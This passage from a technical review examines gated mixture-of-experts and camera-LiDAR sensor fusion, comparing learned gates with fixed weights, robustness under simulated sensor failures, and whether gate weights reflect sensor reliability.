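Here τ describes how much the true gaps vary between types. The second model's weight is the probability that it is the better one, given this estimate and its remaining uncertainty. Suppose this model leads by 4 points on one type, with a standard error of 3, but trails by 1 point on average across related types, and τ is 3. The shrunken gap is 1.5 points and the weight is 0.76. Without shrinkage, the weight would be 0.91.

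On the 2,459 test questions of VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, the system scored 64.3%, compared with 61.7% for the better model alone. The weights were close to 0 or 1 on six of the eight question types. On the other two, ordering objects by when they first appear and estimating room size, the mixture beat the better model by 3.9 and 1.4 points. The experiments didn't include an equal-weight average, so they show that combining the models helped, but not whether estimating the weights did.

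### Learned weights against simple ones

Veselý and Jitaru compared a learned gate with fixed uniform weights on four tasks, using 2 to 32 experts and several network sizes. The learned gate did better on average in every setting, and adding one gate improved performance on the house-number task by about 20%. However, the design favoured the gate. The experts were deliberately too small for the tasks, so they had much to gain from dividing the work. They also trained together with the gate, so the learned and fixed weights were tested on different sets of experts.

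Replacing one gate with the average of several improved the results further on three of the four tasks, by up to about 10%. The gains levelled off at around 16 gates. Averaging also made the weights more even on each input. These results fit the estimation-error explanation, since averaging several noisy estimates of the weights removes some of the noise, but Veselý and Jitaru didn't test that directly.

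*Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) combines experts that are already trained and often disagree. The experts are three copies of one language model, instructed to answer as specialists in medicine, physics and computer science respectively. They answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The system weights each expert by how much the final answer probabilities would change without it, given the content of the question.

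Fixed weights tuned once on labelled data and question-dependent weights both reached 66.54% accuracy. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 66.03 and 65.93 respectively. The paper describes the context-aware methods as better than their static counterparts on every classification measure, but this comparison shows a tie. With three trials and standard deviations of about four points, the experiment could not have detected a small difference. Picking one expert at random scored 62.62%, so combining the experts helped.

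The context-aware methods did have a lower ECE. The best-calibrated one uses the content of the question but computes the answer from a joint probability model rather than a weighted average, and its accuracy was 64.83%. An engineer choosing between these systems would have to decide whether better confidence estimates are worth losing almost two points of accuracy.

Other comparisons depend heavily on how researchers trained the simple baseline. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on recognising indoor scenes from colour and depth images, with heavy noise on half of the sensor inputs. It scored 55.6%, compared with 52.0% for late fusion, which averages the two experts equally. In an ablation, the extra training term alone reached 55.4%, and the full method, which adds uncertainty-based weights, reached 55.8%, so most of the gain came from the training rather than from weighting each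 input.

When Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment, late fusion, the simple baseline, scored 60.6% and the method of Zhang and colleagues scored 60.2%. Late fusion's score differed by more than eight points between the two papers, over twice the advantage that the first paper reported. Cao and colleagues' own sample-wise method beat late fusion in their tests, by 2.0 points under heavy noise and 1.3 points on clean data.

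### When the weaker expert improves

In *Multimodal Negative Learning*, Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead trained the weaker expert better. Their extra loss uses the stronger expert's predictions to teach the weaker one which answers to rule out, without forcing it to copy the stronger expert's choice. They added this loss to late fusion and to sample-wise methods.

On MVSA, which asks for the sentiment of social-media posts with text and an image, accuracy under moderate noise was:

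| | Without the extra loss | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Late fusion (equal weights) | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Sample-wise method of Zhang and colleagues | 73.9% | 74.1% |
| Sample-wise method of Cao and colleagues | 74.4% | 74.1% |

The sample-wise methods initially led by more than ten points, but the lead disappeared once the weaker expert was better trained. On this dataset, the gates seem to have mainly compensated for a badly trained expert. Gong and colleagues explain that sample-wise methods give the weaker expert little weight, so improving it barely changes the combined prediction.

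Equal weights were also better on clean recordings from CREMA-D, where the task is to recognise an actor's emotion from sound and video. Late fusion scored 68.0%, and four sample-wise methods scored between 63.3% and 67.1%. With the extra loss, late fusion reached 73.7% and the best sample-wise method 69.2%. Cao and colleagues had found the opposite for two of those methods, which scored 63.0% and 63.3% against 61.8% for late fusion. Their video expert was much weaker, at 43.6% alone compared with 56.2% in the later experiments. Sample-wise weighting may have helped there because one expert was so often wrong, and late fusion may have overtaken it once both were competent. This is only a guess, because the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways.

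Gong and colleagues also derive a formula that shows how concentrated weights can reduce robustness. Let ξᵢ be expert i's margin, the amount by which its score for the right class exceeds its score for the closest competitor. Let τᵢ now be the most that this margin can change per unit of change in the input. With two experts, the combined prediction stays correct for any disturbance smaller than

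(w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂) / √((w₁τ₁)² + (w₂τ₂)²)

The best weights are proportional to ξᵢ/τᵢ², each expert's margin divided by the square of its sensitivity. If both sensitivities are 1 and the margins are 2 and 1, the best weights are 2/3 and 1/3, which guarantee correctness up to a disturbance of 2.24. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 guarantee 2.10, slightly less than the 2.12 from equal weights, even though the favoured expert has twice the margin. Giving that expert all the weight guarantees 2.0. The formula assumes the weights stay constant while the input changes, so it omits the risk that the disturbance also misleads the gate.

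### Giving the baseline the same training

Robustness tests usually add noise at test time, which favors models trained on similar noise. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026), in *BioSync*, found that this advantage had inflated their own earlier result. Their model computes a health score from summary features of wearable sensor data. One branch weights the sensors' features for each person with softmax attention, which works much like a gate, and a parallel linear branch uses the same weights for everyone. They compared the model with a logistic regression on all the features, which also applies the same coefficients to every person.

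The first test used simulated data for 360 people with four sensors each: heart rate, brain waves, movement and speech. At test time, noise replaced one random sensor's features for some of the people. Both models trained on corrupted data, but the attention model received new random corruption in each of its 500 passes, while the regression received only three corrupted copies. The attention model's AUROC was 0.008 to 0.018 higher, where 0.5 is random guessing. This lead came from the unequal exposure to noise. When the regression received 100 corrupted copies, the differences were between −0.003 and +0.001, and every confidence interval included zero.

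The attention model kept some advantage after the correction. In a second simulated group with only two sets of features, one for the heart and one for behaviour, it led by 0.025 to 0.053 when at least 20% of people had a corrupted sensor, even against the regression with 100 copies. It trailed by 0.016 on clean data. The researchers suggest that a nonlinear model, unlike a linear one, can limit the influence of extreme noise values, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the gain would come from nonlinearity and not necessarily from weighting each sample separately.

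A separate test used bursts of noise that always hit the same two sensors. Performance barely fell for any model, because training on noisy data reduced even the fixed weights on those sensors. Fixed weights are enough when a sensor is always unreliable. When noise could hit any sensor, the regression's score fell from 0.930 to 0.821, and the attention model did no better.

Soft voting, which trains one model per sensor and averages their predicted probabilities equally, was the hardest baseline to beat. It had a higher AUROC than the attention model in all seven simulated settings where each sensor was either informative by itself or useless. One of these settings varied the sensors' reliability from person to person, which should favour weights chosen for each sample, but soft voting scored 0.801 and the attention model 0.783.

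The order reversed when the label depended on a combination of sensors. The researchers made the label positive if a heart signal and a brain signal had the same sign, so neither signal helped alone. With 1,440 people, the attention model scored 0.935 and soft voting scored 0.890, but a tuned ordinary neural network on all the features scored 0.975. A model has to process the sensors' features together to learn this kind of label. Averaging separate predictions isn't enough, and neither is a gate that only reweights those predictions by sensor quality.

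A mixture variant of the model had the smallest worst-case shortfall across 11 new settings. It was never more than 0.034 behind the best method, while the worst shortfalls of six other model families ranged from 0.048 to 0.107. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues thus found more evidence that a mixture is a safe choice when the setting isn't known in advance than that it is the best method in a known setting.

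### Why averaging calibrated forecasts can spoil their calibration

A weighted average can be badly calibrated even if every expert is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a car is present on half of the frames, and the camera and LiDAR experts each report either 0.8 or 0.2. Each expert is calibrated, and their errors are independent. When both report 0.8, the probability of a car is

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

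but every weighted average of 0.8 and 0.8 is 0.8. Two independent pieces of evidence justify more confidence than either one alone, and weights that sum to one can never produce a probability above the highest expert's. The experts agree on 68% of frames, where the average is off by 0.14. They disagree on the rest, where equal weights correctly give 0.5. The ECE rises from zero for each expert to 0.096 for their average.

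The same thing happens with any fixed weights whenever calibrated experts sometimes disagree. Let Y be 1 if there is a car and 0 if there isn't, and let pᵢ be expert i's forecast. Among the cases where a calibrated expert reports p, the average of Y is p, and it follows that Cov(pᵢ, Y) = Var(pᵢ). For the weighted average p̄ = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ,

Cov(p̄, Y) = Σᵢ wᵢ Var(pᵢ) ≥ Var(p̄)

The two sides are equal only if all experts with positive weight always give the same forecast. Otherwise the outcome varies more strongly with p̄ than it would if p̄ were calibrated. The average is therefore underconfident, with its high probabilities too low and its low ones too high.

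This proof doesn't apply to a gate, whose weights change with the input. An expert may be calibrated only on average, so a gate that relies on it for only some inputs can make the combined prediction underconfident or overconfident. Suppose the LiDAR expert gives a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time over all its driving data, but 95% of the time in clear weather and 45% in fog, with fog on a tenth of the frames. If a gate relies on the LiDAR only in clear weather, the combined prediction is underconfident, because its confidence is 0.9 but it is right 95% of the time. If a faulty gate relies on the LiDAR only in fog, the combined prediction is overconfident, because its confidence is still 0.9 but it is right only 45% of the time.

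Engineers should therefore measure and correct calibration on the combined output, after the gate. One common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the final class scores by a single number tuned on held-out data. Like a fixed weight, that number is the same for every input. If the held-out drives are mostly in clear weather, where predictions are underconfident, temperature scaling sharpens every prediction, including the overconfident ones in fog.

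## How does gated sensor fusion behave when a sensor fails?

Gated detectors can lose all LiDAR input and still keep about half of their accuracy, in tests where many ungated detectors find nothing. The gate is only part of the reason, because it needs a fallback expert that can detect objects from the cameras alone. Whether that expert works depends mostly on how engineers train the system.

### Removing a sensor on purpose

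Most of the evidence comes from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from cars with one LiDAR and six cameras that together cover every direction. A detector has to place a three-dimensional box around each object from ten classes, such as cars and pedestrians. Researchers score it by mean average precision (mAP), counting a prediction as correct if, seen from above, it lies within a set distance of a real object. mAP averages the average precision over the ten classes and over distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

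The nuScenes-R benchmark simulates broken sensors by editing nuScenes driving recordings. Its harshest LiDAR test deletes every point. Milder ones keep only the points within 60 degrees of straight ahead, or delete the points on each object with a probability of 50%. Its camera tests blank the images or cover them with patches of mud. Researchers also often cut the LiDAR from 32 beams to 4. The nuScenes-C benchmark simulates fog, snow and strong sunlight.

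### Working cameras, no detections

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested three camera-LiDAR detectors that scored 66.9, 68.1 and 68.9 mAP with both sensors. Without LiDAR data, all three scored 0.0, although the camera images were intact and a camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same recordings. Without camera data, each detector's score fell by only about ten points.

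Part of the drop comes from how these detectors combine their sensors. They place camera and LiDAR features on a shared bird's-eye grid, stack them, and pass the stack to further layers. Those layers were trained only with LiDAR features present, so an empty LiDAR half is unlike any of their training input. Other detectors depend on LiDAR even more directly. Some take their candidate objects from LiDAR features and use the images only to refine them, as Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*.

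Part of the problem is modality dominance, in which a network comes to rely on the sensor that is easiest to learn from and neglects the rest. LiDAR measures distance directly, so early in training it lowers the loss faster than the cameras do. The camera branch then gets little practice at locating objects by itself.

How badly a detector fails also depends on its training. Sadeghian and colleagues report 12.4 mAP without LiDAR for one version of the BEVFusion detector, while Park and colleagues report 0.0 for the same version. Both report 67.9 with all sensors working.

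The usual remedy is modality dropout. *MambaFusion* (2026) used a dropout probability of 0.15 in training and kept 67.3% of its mAP without LiDAR and 85.2% without cameras. But dropout can reduce accuracy when both sensors work. When Zhang and colleagues added it to one of their three detectors and changed nothing else, mAP with both sensors fell from 66.9 to 56.1. mAP without LiDAR rose from 0.0 to 12.1, which was still much lower than the camera-only detector's.

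### Choosing an expert for each object

MoME, a detector by Park and colleagues, sends each candidate object to one of three experts. One uses the camera, one uses the LiDAR and one uses both. Separate networks first turn the images and the LiDAR points into features. The detector also has a fixed set of object queries, vectors that each represent a possible object at some position around the car. For each query, the router projects that position onto the LiDAR's bird's-eye grid and onto a camera image. It reads only the features in a small window around each projected point and uses a softmax to turn them into a probability for each expert. The expert with the highest probability then predicts the object's class and box.

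Park and colleagues first train the three experts for 20 epochs. Every query goes through all three, and each expert has its own detection loss, so a strong LiDAR expert can't deprive the camera expert of training. They then freeze the experts and train the router for two epochs, removing the LiDAR in a third of the cases, the cameras in another third, and neither in the rest. The router's training label is the expert that matches the remaining sensors.

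They compared MoME with CMT, an earlier detector that also trained with modality dropout but passes every query through one shared decoder:

| Condition | CMT (mAP) | MoME (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors working | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| 4 LiDAR beams instead of 32 | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| LiDAR points only within 60° of straight ahead | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| Points on objects deleted at random | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| No LiDAR | 38.3 | 42.5 |
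| No cameras | 61.7 | 63.6 |

MoME's largest gain came when the LiDAR covered only the area in front of the car. The router sent 62% of queries to the camera expert and the rest to the combined expert, which makes sense when the LiDAR works in only some directions. Limiting the router to small windows of features was essential in this test, where a router that used all the features at once scored 25.7 instead of 50.6. That router did almost as well as the windowed one when the LiDAR was missing entirely.

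In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, MoME's lead over CMT without LiDAR was 2.8 points instead of 4.2.

Park and colleagues also tried the three experts without a router, keeping whichever prediction had the highest confidence. With both sensors working, this scored 33.4 mAP, compared with 70.3 for the single decoder. The experts had been trained separately, so their confidence scores were not comparable. Adding the router raised mAP to 71.0.

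In *SARFusion*, Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) kept the three experts and gave the router a summary of the whole scene as well as the features near each object. They trained this summary to match short text descriptions of the driving conditions. Adding the summary raised mAP in normal conditions from 70.8 to 71.1 with the text training, but lowered it to 69.6 without.

Zhao and colleagues report that SARFusion scored 69.2 in simulated fog, 7.8 points above the best competitor in their comparison, CMT, at 61.4. Park and colleagues had measured CMT at 66.3 in simulated fog and MoME, which Zhao and colleagues did not include, at 67.9. Against those figures, SARFusion's lead would be 2.9 points over CMT and 1.3 over MoME.

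### One gate value for each frame

Zhang and colleagues' own design, Grace-BEV, is closer to the soft gate over a camera expert and a LiDAR expert. Its two experts both turn camera images into features on the bird's-eye grid. A camera image doesn't directly show distance, so each expert must estimate depth before placing a feature on the grid. Expert A uses the LiDAR to guide the placement. Expert B uses only the images, so it is the fallback when the LiDAR fails.

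The gate reads the LiDAR features, takes their average and maximum over the whole grid, and passes these numbers through a small network that outputs one value α between 0 and 1. The combined image features are

F = α · F_A + (1 − α) · F_B

With two experts, this is the same as a softmax whose logit gap is ln(α / (1 − α)). A second block stacks F with the LiDAR features and multiplies every element by its own learned number between 0 and 1, so it can weaken the LiDAR features in some places and not others. The two parts add 1.2 million parameters to a detector with 40.8 million, and about 0.05 milliseconds to its running time of 41 milliseconds.

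Training has three phases:

1. Expert B starts from a finished camera-only detector and trains without LiDAR.
2. The gate and the second block train while the networks that feed them stay frozen. Modality dropout removes the LiDAR in 25% of cases and the cameras in 25%.
3. Everything trains together at a very low learning rate, with the same dropout.

Adding Grace-BEV to the three detectors that had scored zero gave these mAP scores:

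| Detector | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| BEVFusion-AD | 68.1 | 0.0 | 57.3 |
| with Grace-BEV | 69.2 | 34.7 | 65.7 |
| GraphBEV | 68.9 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| with Grace-BEV | 69.3 | 34.2 | 64.2 |

The scores improved in normal conditions too, so here robustness didn't cost accuracy as it did with dropout alone.

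Without LiDAR, the full Grace-BEV system scored 32.8, almost the same as the 32.6 scored by the camera-only detector that supplied Expert B. A car's software can easily check whether a LiDAR has stopped sending data, so a simple rule that switched to a separate camera-only detector would do about as well in this test, though it would require storing a second detector.

The evidence for Grace-BEV is stronger when a sensor fails only partly. With LiDAR points only within 60 degrees of straight ahead, the first detector in the table scored 20.2 without Grace-BEV and 41.1 with it. The score with Grace-BEV was 8.5 points above the camera-only detector's, so the system was using what remained of the LiDAR. MoME scored 48.6 in the same comparison. It has a larger network, but it can also choose a different expert for each direction, while Grace-BEV has one α for the whole frame. Zhang and colleagues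 suggest letting the weights vary across the grid as a next step.

### How much the learned gate matters

To isolate the gate, Zhang and colleagues kept the finished network fixed and replaced only α:

| How α was set | 4 beams | No LiDAR | LiDAR in front only | Points on objects deleted | No cameras | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gate | 46.9 | 32.8 | 41.1 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 48.9 |
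| Rule based on point density | 45.3 | 29.4 | 37.0 | 54.2 | 59.4 | 45.1 |
| Expert B only (α = 0) | 32.6 | 31.6 | 38.0 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 39.1 |
| Fixed at α = 0.5 | 25.6 | 24.1 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 35.5 |
| Expert A only (α = 1) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 25.3 | 61.2 | 19.4 |

Two other rules, based on the number of LiDAR points and how much of the surroundings those points covered, both averaged 44.6. Each rule computes α from the raw points with a fixed formula. So a hand-written rule gave most of the benefit of varying the weights, and learning them added about four more points to the average.

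Mixing the experts also helped. Choosing the better single expert for each known type of failure would give an average of 41.3, well below the learned gate. But the comparison favours the learned gate, because the rest of the network trained with it and received unfamiliar mixtures under every other policy. A fairer test would train a separate network for each policy.

The gate's value α averaged 0.81 with both sensors working and fell only to about 0.49 without LiDAR. Expert A still got about half of the weight, even though it depends on the LiDAR and scores 0.0 without it. Zhang and colleagues say α is not a calibrated estimate of the LiDAR's reliability, since training only adjusts it to improve the detections.

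The average α of 0.49 is also hard to reconcile with the table. Without LiDAR, fixed α values of 0, 0.5 and 1 score 31.6, 24.1 and 0.0, so an average of 0.49 should give about 24, but the learned gate scored 32.8. This could happen if α varied widely from frame to frame. But the gate reads only LiDAR features, and an empty point cloud should produce the same features in every frame. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the 0.49 is weaker evidence than the detection scores of how the gate works.

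Weighting by sensor reliability also helped modestly in ReliFusion, Sadeghian and colleagues' detector, which multiplies each sensor's contribution by a separate confidence score. With LiDAR missing, the full system scored 24.6 and a version without this weighting scored 20.4. A module that improves the camera features by combining the six camera views and several moments in time raised the score more, from 5.1 to 17.2.

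### Why the order of training matters

When Zhang and colleagues skipped the phases and trained the whole of Grace-BEV at once, it collapsed:

| Training | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three phases | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| Nothing frozen in phase 2 | 65.6 | 24.7 | 57.4 |
| No phase 2 | 65.1 | 21.4 | 56.8 |
| Expert B trained from scratch in phase 1 | 64.2 | 17.6 | 55.1 |
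| Everything trained at once | 41.6 | 4.8 | 38.9 |
| No phase 1 | 23.4 | 2.1 | 21.8 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative because those systems are within about four points of the best one when both sensors work, but score 11 to 15 points lower than it does without LiDAR. An engineer who tested only in normal conditions would see just the small difference. The last two rows are less useful as evidence of modality dominance because those systems score at least 25 points below the ordinary detector even with both sensors working, so they failed to learn the task properly.

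The choice of which sensor to drop during training matters as much as the phases. When modality dropout removed only the cameras and never the LiDAR, mAP without LiDAR was 5.2, even though Expert B had been trained alone in phase 1. Dropping the LiDAR in 10% of cases raised mAP without LiDAR to 22.1, and dropping it in 25% raised it to 32.8. When dropout removed only the LiDAR, mAP without cameras fell from 63.6 to 34.8. Training a fallback expert is therefore not enough, because the gate and the layers after it must also be trained with the sensor missing.

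Other detectors also benefit from staged training. SARFusion scored 71.1 when its experts, scene summary and router were trained in turn, and 65.7 when they were trained together. Zhao and colleagues suspect that joint training creates a feedback loop in which an untrained router's unstable choices weaken the experts. Lin and colleagues, whose detector has one expert for each kind of weather, first trained a single expert on all weather and copied it to the other six. This raised average precision on real recordings of sleet from 53.2 with direct training to 72.9. Without this step, the experts for rare weather would have had very few examples to learn from.

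### When both sensors degrade

A gate can shift weight only to a sensor that still works. Snow interferes with both, and the nuScenes-C version of it corrupts the images, deletes LiDAR points and adds false ones. Zhang and colleagues tested five levels of severity, with these mAP scores at four of them:

| Detector | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only (DETR3D) | 11.4 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
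| LiDAR only (CenterPoint) | 54.7 | 28.5 | 11.9 | 1.3 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 59.4 | 28.1 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 61.0 | 31.8 | 12.1 | 2.5 |

At level 5, Grace-BEV multiplies the score by five, but the detector is still useless. At level 4, the ordinary fused detector does worse than the LiDAR alone because of the ruined images. Grace-BEV roughly matches the LiDAR-only detector, much as it matched the camera-only detector when the LiDAR was missing.

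The gains were larger where some information survived. At the highest severity, Grace-BEV raised the score from 37.4 to 44.0 in rain and from 50.0 to 55.4 in fog. Over all 25 combinations of weather and severity, it improved each of the three detectors by 1 to 7 points.

Radar can help when both the camera and the LiDAR struggle, because rain and fog affect it much less. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) includes a real case in which snow had built up on the LiDAR and blocked its forward view, but the detector still found the vehicles ahead with its camera and radar. One scene can't show how reliably the detector does this, but few published examples involve a sensor that failed on the road.

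### Simulated failures and real ones

Gated systems improve most on the test that deletes all the LiDAR points, which is exactly the condition that modality dropout creates in training. The score without LiDAR therefore measures how well a system handles a failure it was trained on, and is weaker evidence of how it handles other failures.

Simulated weather is an imperfect stand-in too. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) scored many models that label every pixel of a street image on both artificially corrupted images and real photographs taken in bad conditions. Averaged over all corruptions, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.759, so models that did well on one usually did well on the other. The correlation was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and it was 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and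 real night scenes. These models used only cameras, and a correlation across models doesn't show how much any one model's score will drop. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the small leads in simulated fog described above.

Choosing the wrong expert can sharply reduce detection accuracy. Lin and colleagues tested their weather experts on K-Radar, which contains recordings made in real fog, sleet and snow. In fog, the detector had an average precision of 95.3 with a gate that uses the camera image. A gate that uses the LiDAR and radar points recognised fog only about half the time, and with it the detector scored 11.4. The original detector, which has no gate, scored 88.6. Wrong choices did little harm in overcast weather. The LiDAR and radar gate identified overcast weather correctly only 12% of the time, yet the detector scored 89.3, compared with 90.0 with the camera gate,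 presumably because the experts for overcast and normal weather are nearly interchangeable.

On the same recordings, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, found that adding a camera to a LiDAR-radar detector helped in normal weather but gave little or no gain in bad weather, and sometimes hurt, because snow or rain on the lens had ruined parts of the image. Learning a weight for each image region from the detection loss alone could make the results worse. They instead labelled the recordings by how much of the camera image the weather had covered, and used these labels to train a map of which regions to trust. This raised average precision by up to 7.4 points over the LiDAR-radar detector. The labels describe real dirt and snow, so they are closer to actual failures than blanked images are, but someone has to produce them.

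Sensors also fail for reasons other than weather. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort sensor faults into hardware, environmental, calibration, software and combined faults. Examples include a LiDAR whose laser is losing power, dead camera pixels, and sensors whose clocks or alignment have drifted apart. They found that public datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather and contain few other kinds of fault. They released software that injects 94 kinds of fault into recorded data, but these faults are also simulated.

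Zhang and colleagues tested two faults that leave both sensors running. They rotated the assumed alignment between camera and LiDAR by up to 5 degrees and shifted it by up to half a metre, and they delayed one sensor by up to three frames. Grace-BEV outperformed the ordinary detector in both tests, but the gate probably contributed little to that lead. A misaligned LiDAR still returns a full point cloud, so the average and maximum that the gate takes as input would hardly change.

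## Do the gate's weights show which component is reliable?

For some gates and some faults, the weights show which component is reliable, but training a gate for the final task doesn't guarantee this. If the gate gives the LiDAR 0.12 and the camera 0.88, something may be wrong with the LiDAR, but the weights alone don't establish that. An alarm that goes off whenever a sensor's weight drops is therefore not always a dependable way to detect faults.

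One reason the gate's weights can mislead about reliability is that softmax weights are relative. Suppose the camera expert is right on 90% of frames and the LiDAR expert on 89%, and the gate's input doesn't indicate which will be right on a given frame. The separate-error loss then pushes almost all the weight to the camera. If mud covers both sensors, the weights still sum to one, and they can stay at 0.5 each while both predictions are useless. Even if a gate meets the covariance condition, giving each expert less weight where its loss is higher, a weight of 0.12 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate.

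### Why training leaves the weights undetermined

Each expert contributes its weight times its output, and the blended loss depends only on the sum of these products. Suppose two experts give raw scores of 10 and 1 for "car", and the gate gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8. They contribute 2 and 0.8, so the first expert supplies 71% of the total even though its weight is only 0.2.

Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give the same total if the experts' scores were 2.5 and 4. More generally, for any other positive weights wᵢ′ that sum to one, rescaling the outputs to

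fᵢ′ = (wᵢ / wᵢ′) · fᵢ

leaves Σᵢ wᵢ′fᵢ′ equal to Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ. If the ratio wᵢ/wᵢ′ is the same for every input, an expert can make this change just by scaling its last layer. The loss can't distinguish the two systems, so the final weights depend partly on where training started.

Weights are easier to interpret when something fixes the scale of the outputs. Probabilities can't exceed 1. The separate-error and mixture losses compare each expert's own output with the target, so an expert can't make its output ten times larger without raising its loss. Systems that mix internal features usually have no such limit. Grace-BEV's gate, for example, kept a value of about 0.49 on an expert that scored zero without LiDAR.

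A similar ambiguity appears in systems that estimate uncertainty explicitly. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, built a model that detects an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and 50 laboratory measurements. Each expert outputs a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for a set of hidden quantities. The model combines the means according to their precision, τᵢ = 1/σᵢ², multiplied by a learned reliability weight rᵢ between 0 and 1:

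μ = Σᵢ rᵢτᵢμᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ rᵢτᵢ)

The 1 in the denominator comes from a prior that pulls the result towards zero. Only the product rᵢτᵢ matters, so a weight of 0.5 with a variance of 1 has the same effect as a weight of 0.25 with a variance of 0.5. Palo and colleagues therefore warn against treating rᵢ as a calibrated probability that the input is good. On clean data, the X-ray contributes about 4.6 times as much precision as the ECG, with average products of 0.57 and 0.12, even though their average weights are similar, at 0.55 and 0.45.

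One advantage of these weights over softmax weights is that they don't have to sum to one. If all of them fall, the result moves towards the prior and its variance grows, so the model can represent the case where no input is good.

### An early warning from 2019

Shim, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning*, showed how poorly a gate's weights can reflect the condition of its sensors. They trained networks to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from nine motion signals. In their hardest test, they left a third of the examples clean and replaced eight of the nine signals with random noise in the rest. The training data had the same mix, so the gate was trained on many corrupted examples.

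They then found that an ordinary gate often gave one acceleration signal a weight of about 0.4, and sometimes more, when that signal was pure noise. The same gate often gave the signal a low weight when it was the only clean one.

Their remedy was to train a small side model for each signal, which had to recognise the activity from that signal alone. The training loss became

L = L_main + α · Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ + β · Σᵢ (wᵢ − tᵢ)²

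where Lᵢ is the side model's loss and tᵢ is a target weight that is high when Lᵢ is low. The last term pulls the gate's weights towards the targets. With it, the signal's weight stayed between 0.06 and 0.1 when it was noise and mostly between 0.33 and 0.45 when it was the only clean one. A version with the side models but no target weights still sometimes gave the noise more than 0.4, so the targets made the difference.

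Better weights came with moderately better predictions. With one clean signal, accuracy was 62.1% without a gate, 62.9% with the ordinary gate and 67.1% with the target weights. Although the ordinary gate's weights were misplaced, the network did no worse with it than without a gate, perhaps because other layers partly suppressed the noisy features.

### What newer models do when an input degrades

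Palo and colleagues trained their clinical model on examples with missing inputs but never on corrupted ones. They then corrupted one input at a time and recorded its average reliability weight in one trained copy of the model:

| Corruption | Laboratory weight | ECG weight | X-ray weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mild | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Moderate | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
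| Severe | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

The laboratory weight behaves as a reliability measure should. The X-ray weight hardly changes, but this may be reasonable, because blurring the X-ray and adding noise barely changed the model's AUROC (0.758 on clean data and 0.757 at the most severe level). The ECG weight fails as a reliability measure because it falls at first but then rises above its clean value at the most severe level, where the AUROC drops to 0.745. Removing the ECG entirely lowers the AUROC further, to 0.728, so even a very noisy ECG deserved some weight, but not more than a clean one.

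In a second task, predicting death within 48 hours from four kinds of hospital data, the weights barely changed when inputs were corrupted. Under severe corruption, the weight of the structured records fell from 0.951 to 0.944 and that of the physiological time series rose from 0.915 to 0.922, even though corrupting these two inputs did the most harm. Although the weights did not track input quality, they still improved predictions. On validation data with missing inputs, adding them raised the average AUROC from 0.810 to 0.825.

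The weights in a driving model were much more responsive. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, trained a simulated car on camera and LiDAR data with artificial faults, such as mud on the lens or a blocked wedge of the LiDAR's view. For each pixel, the program that adds the fault also records the damage M, from 0 for untouched to 1 for destroyed. The model estimates a variance V for each pixel, and training pushes it towards

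ln V_damaged = ln V_clean + αM

With α = 3, the variance of a destroyed pixel should be about 20 times that of a clean one. The fusion step converts the variances into weights, and a higher variance can only lower the weight. As damage to the LiDAR rose from 0 to 90%, its average weight fell from 0.25 to 0.01 and the camera's rose from 0.50 to 0.69. As damage to the camera rose, its weight fell from 0.50 to 0.38 and the LiDAR's rose from 0.25 to 0.34. These tests used random patterns and ellipses of damage instead of copies of the training faults.

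The model also drove better. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, it scored 42.6 with a corrupted camera and 44.9 with a corrupted LiDAR, compared with 32.1 and 36.4 for a standard fusion model without variance estimates.

Even here, the weights can mislead. A colour shift in the camera image raised the estimated variance by only 10%, though the shift was mild. When both sensors were damaged, the LiDAR's weight fell sharply while the camera's kept rising. The clean weights of 0.50 for the camera and 0.25 for the LiDAR don't mean that the camera is twice as reliable, because the variance estimates have different scales, averaging about 1.0 for the camera and 1.8 for the LiDAR on clean data. Comparing a sensor's weight with its own usual value is safer than comparing it with the other sensor's weight.

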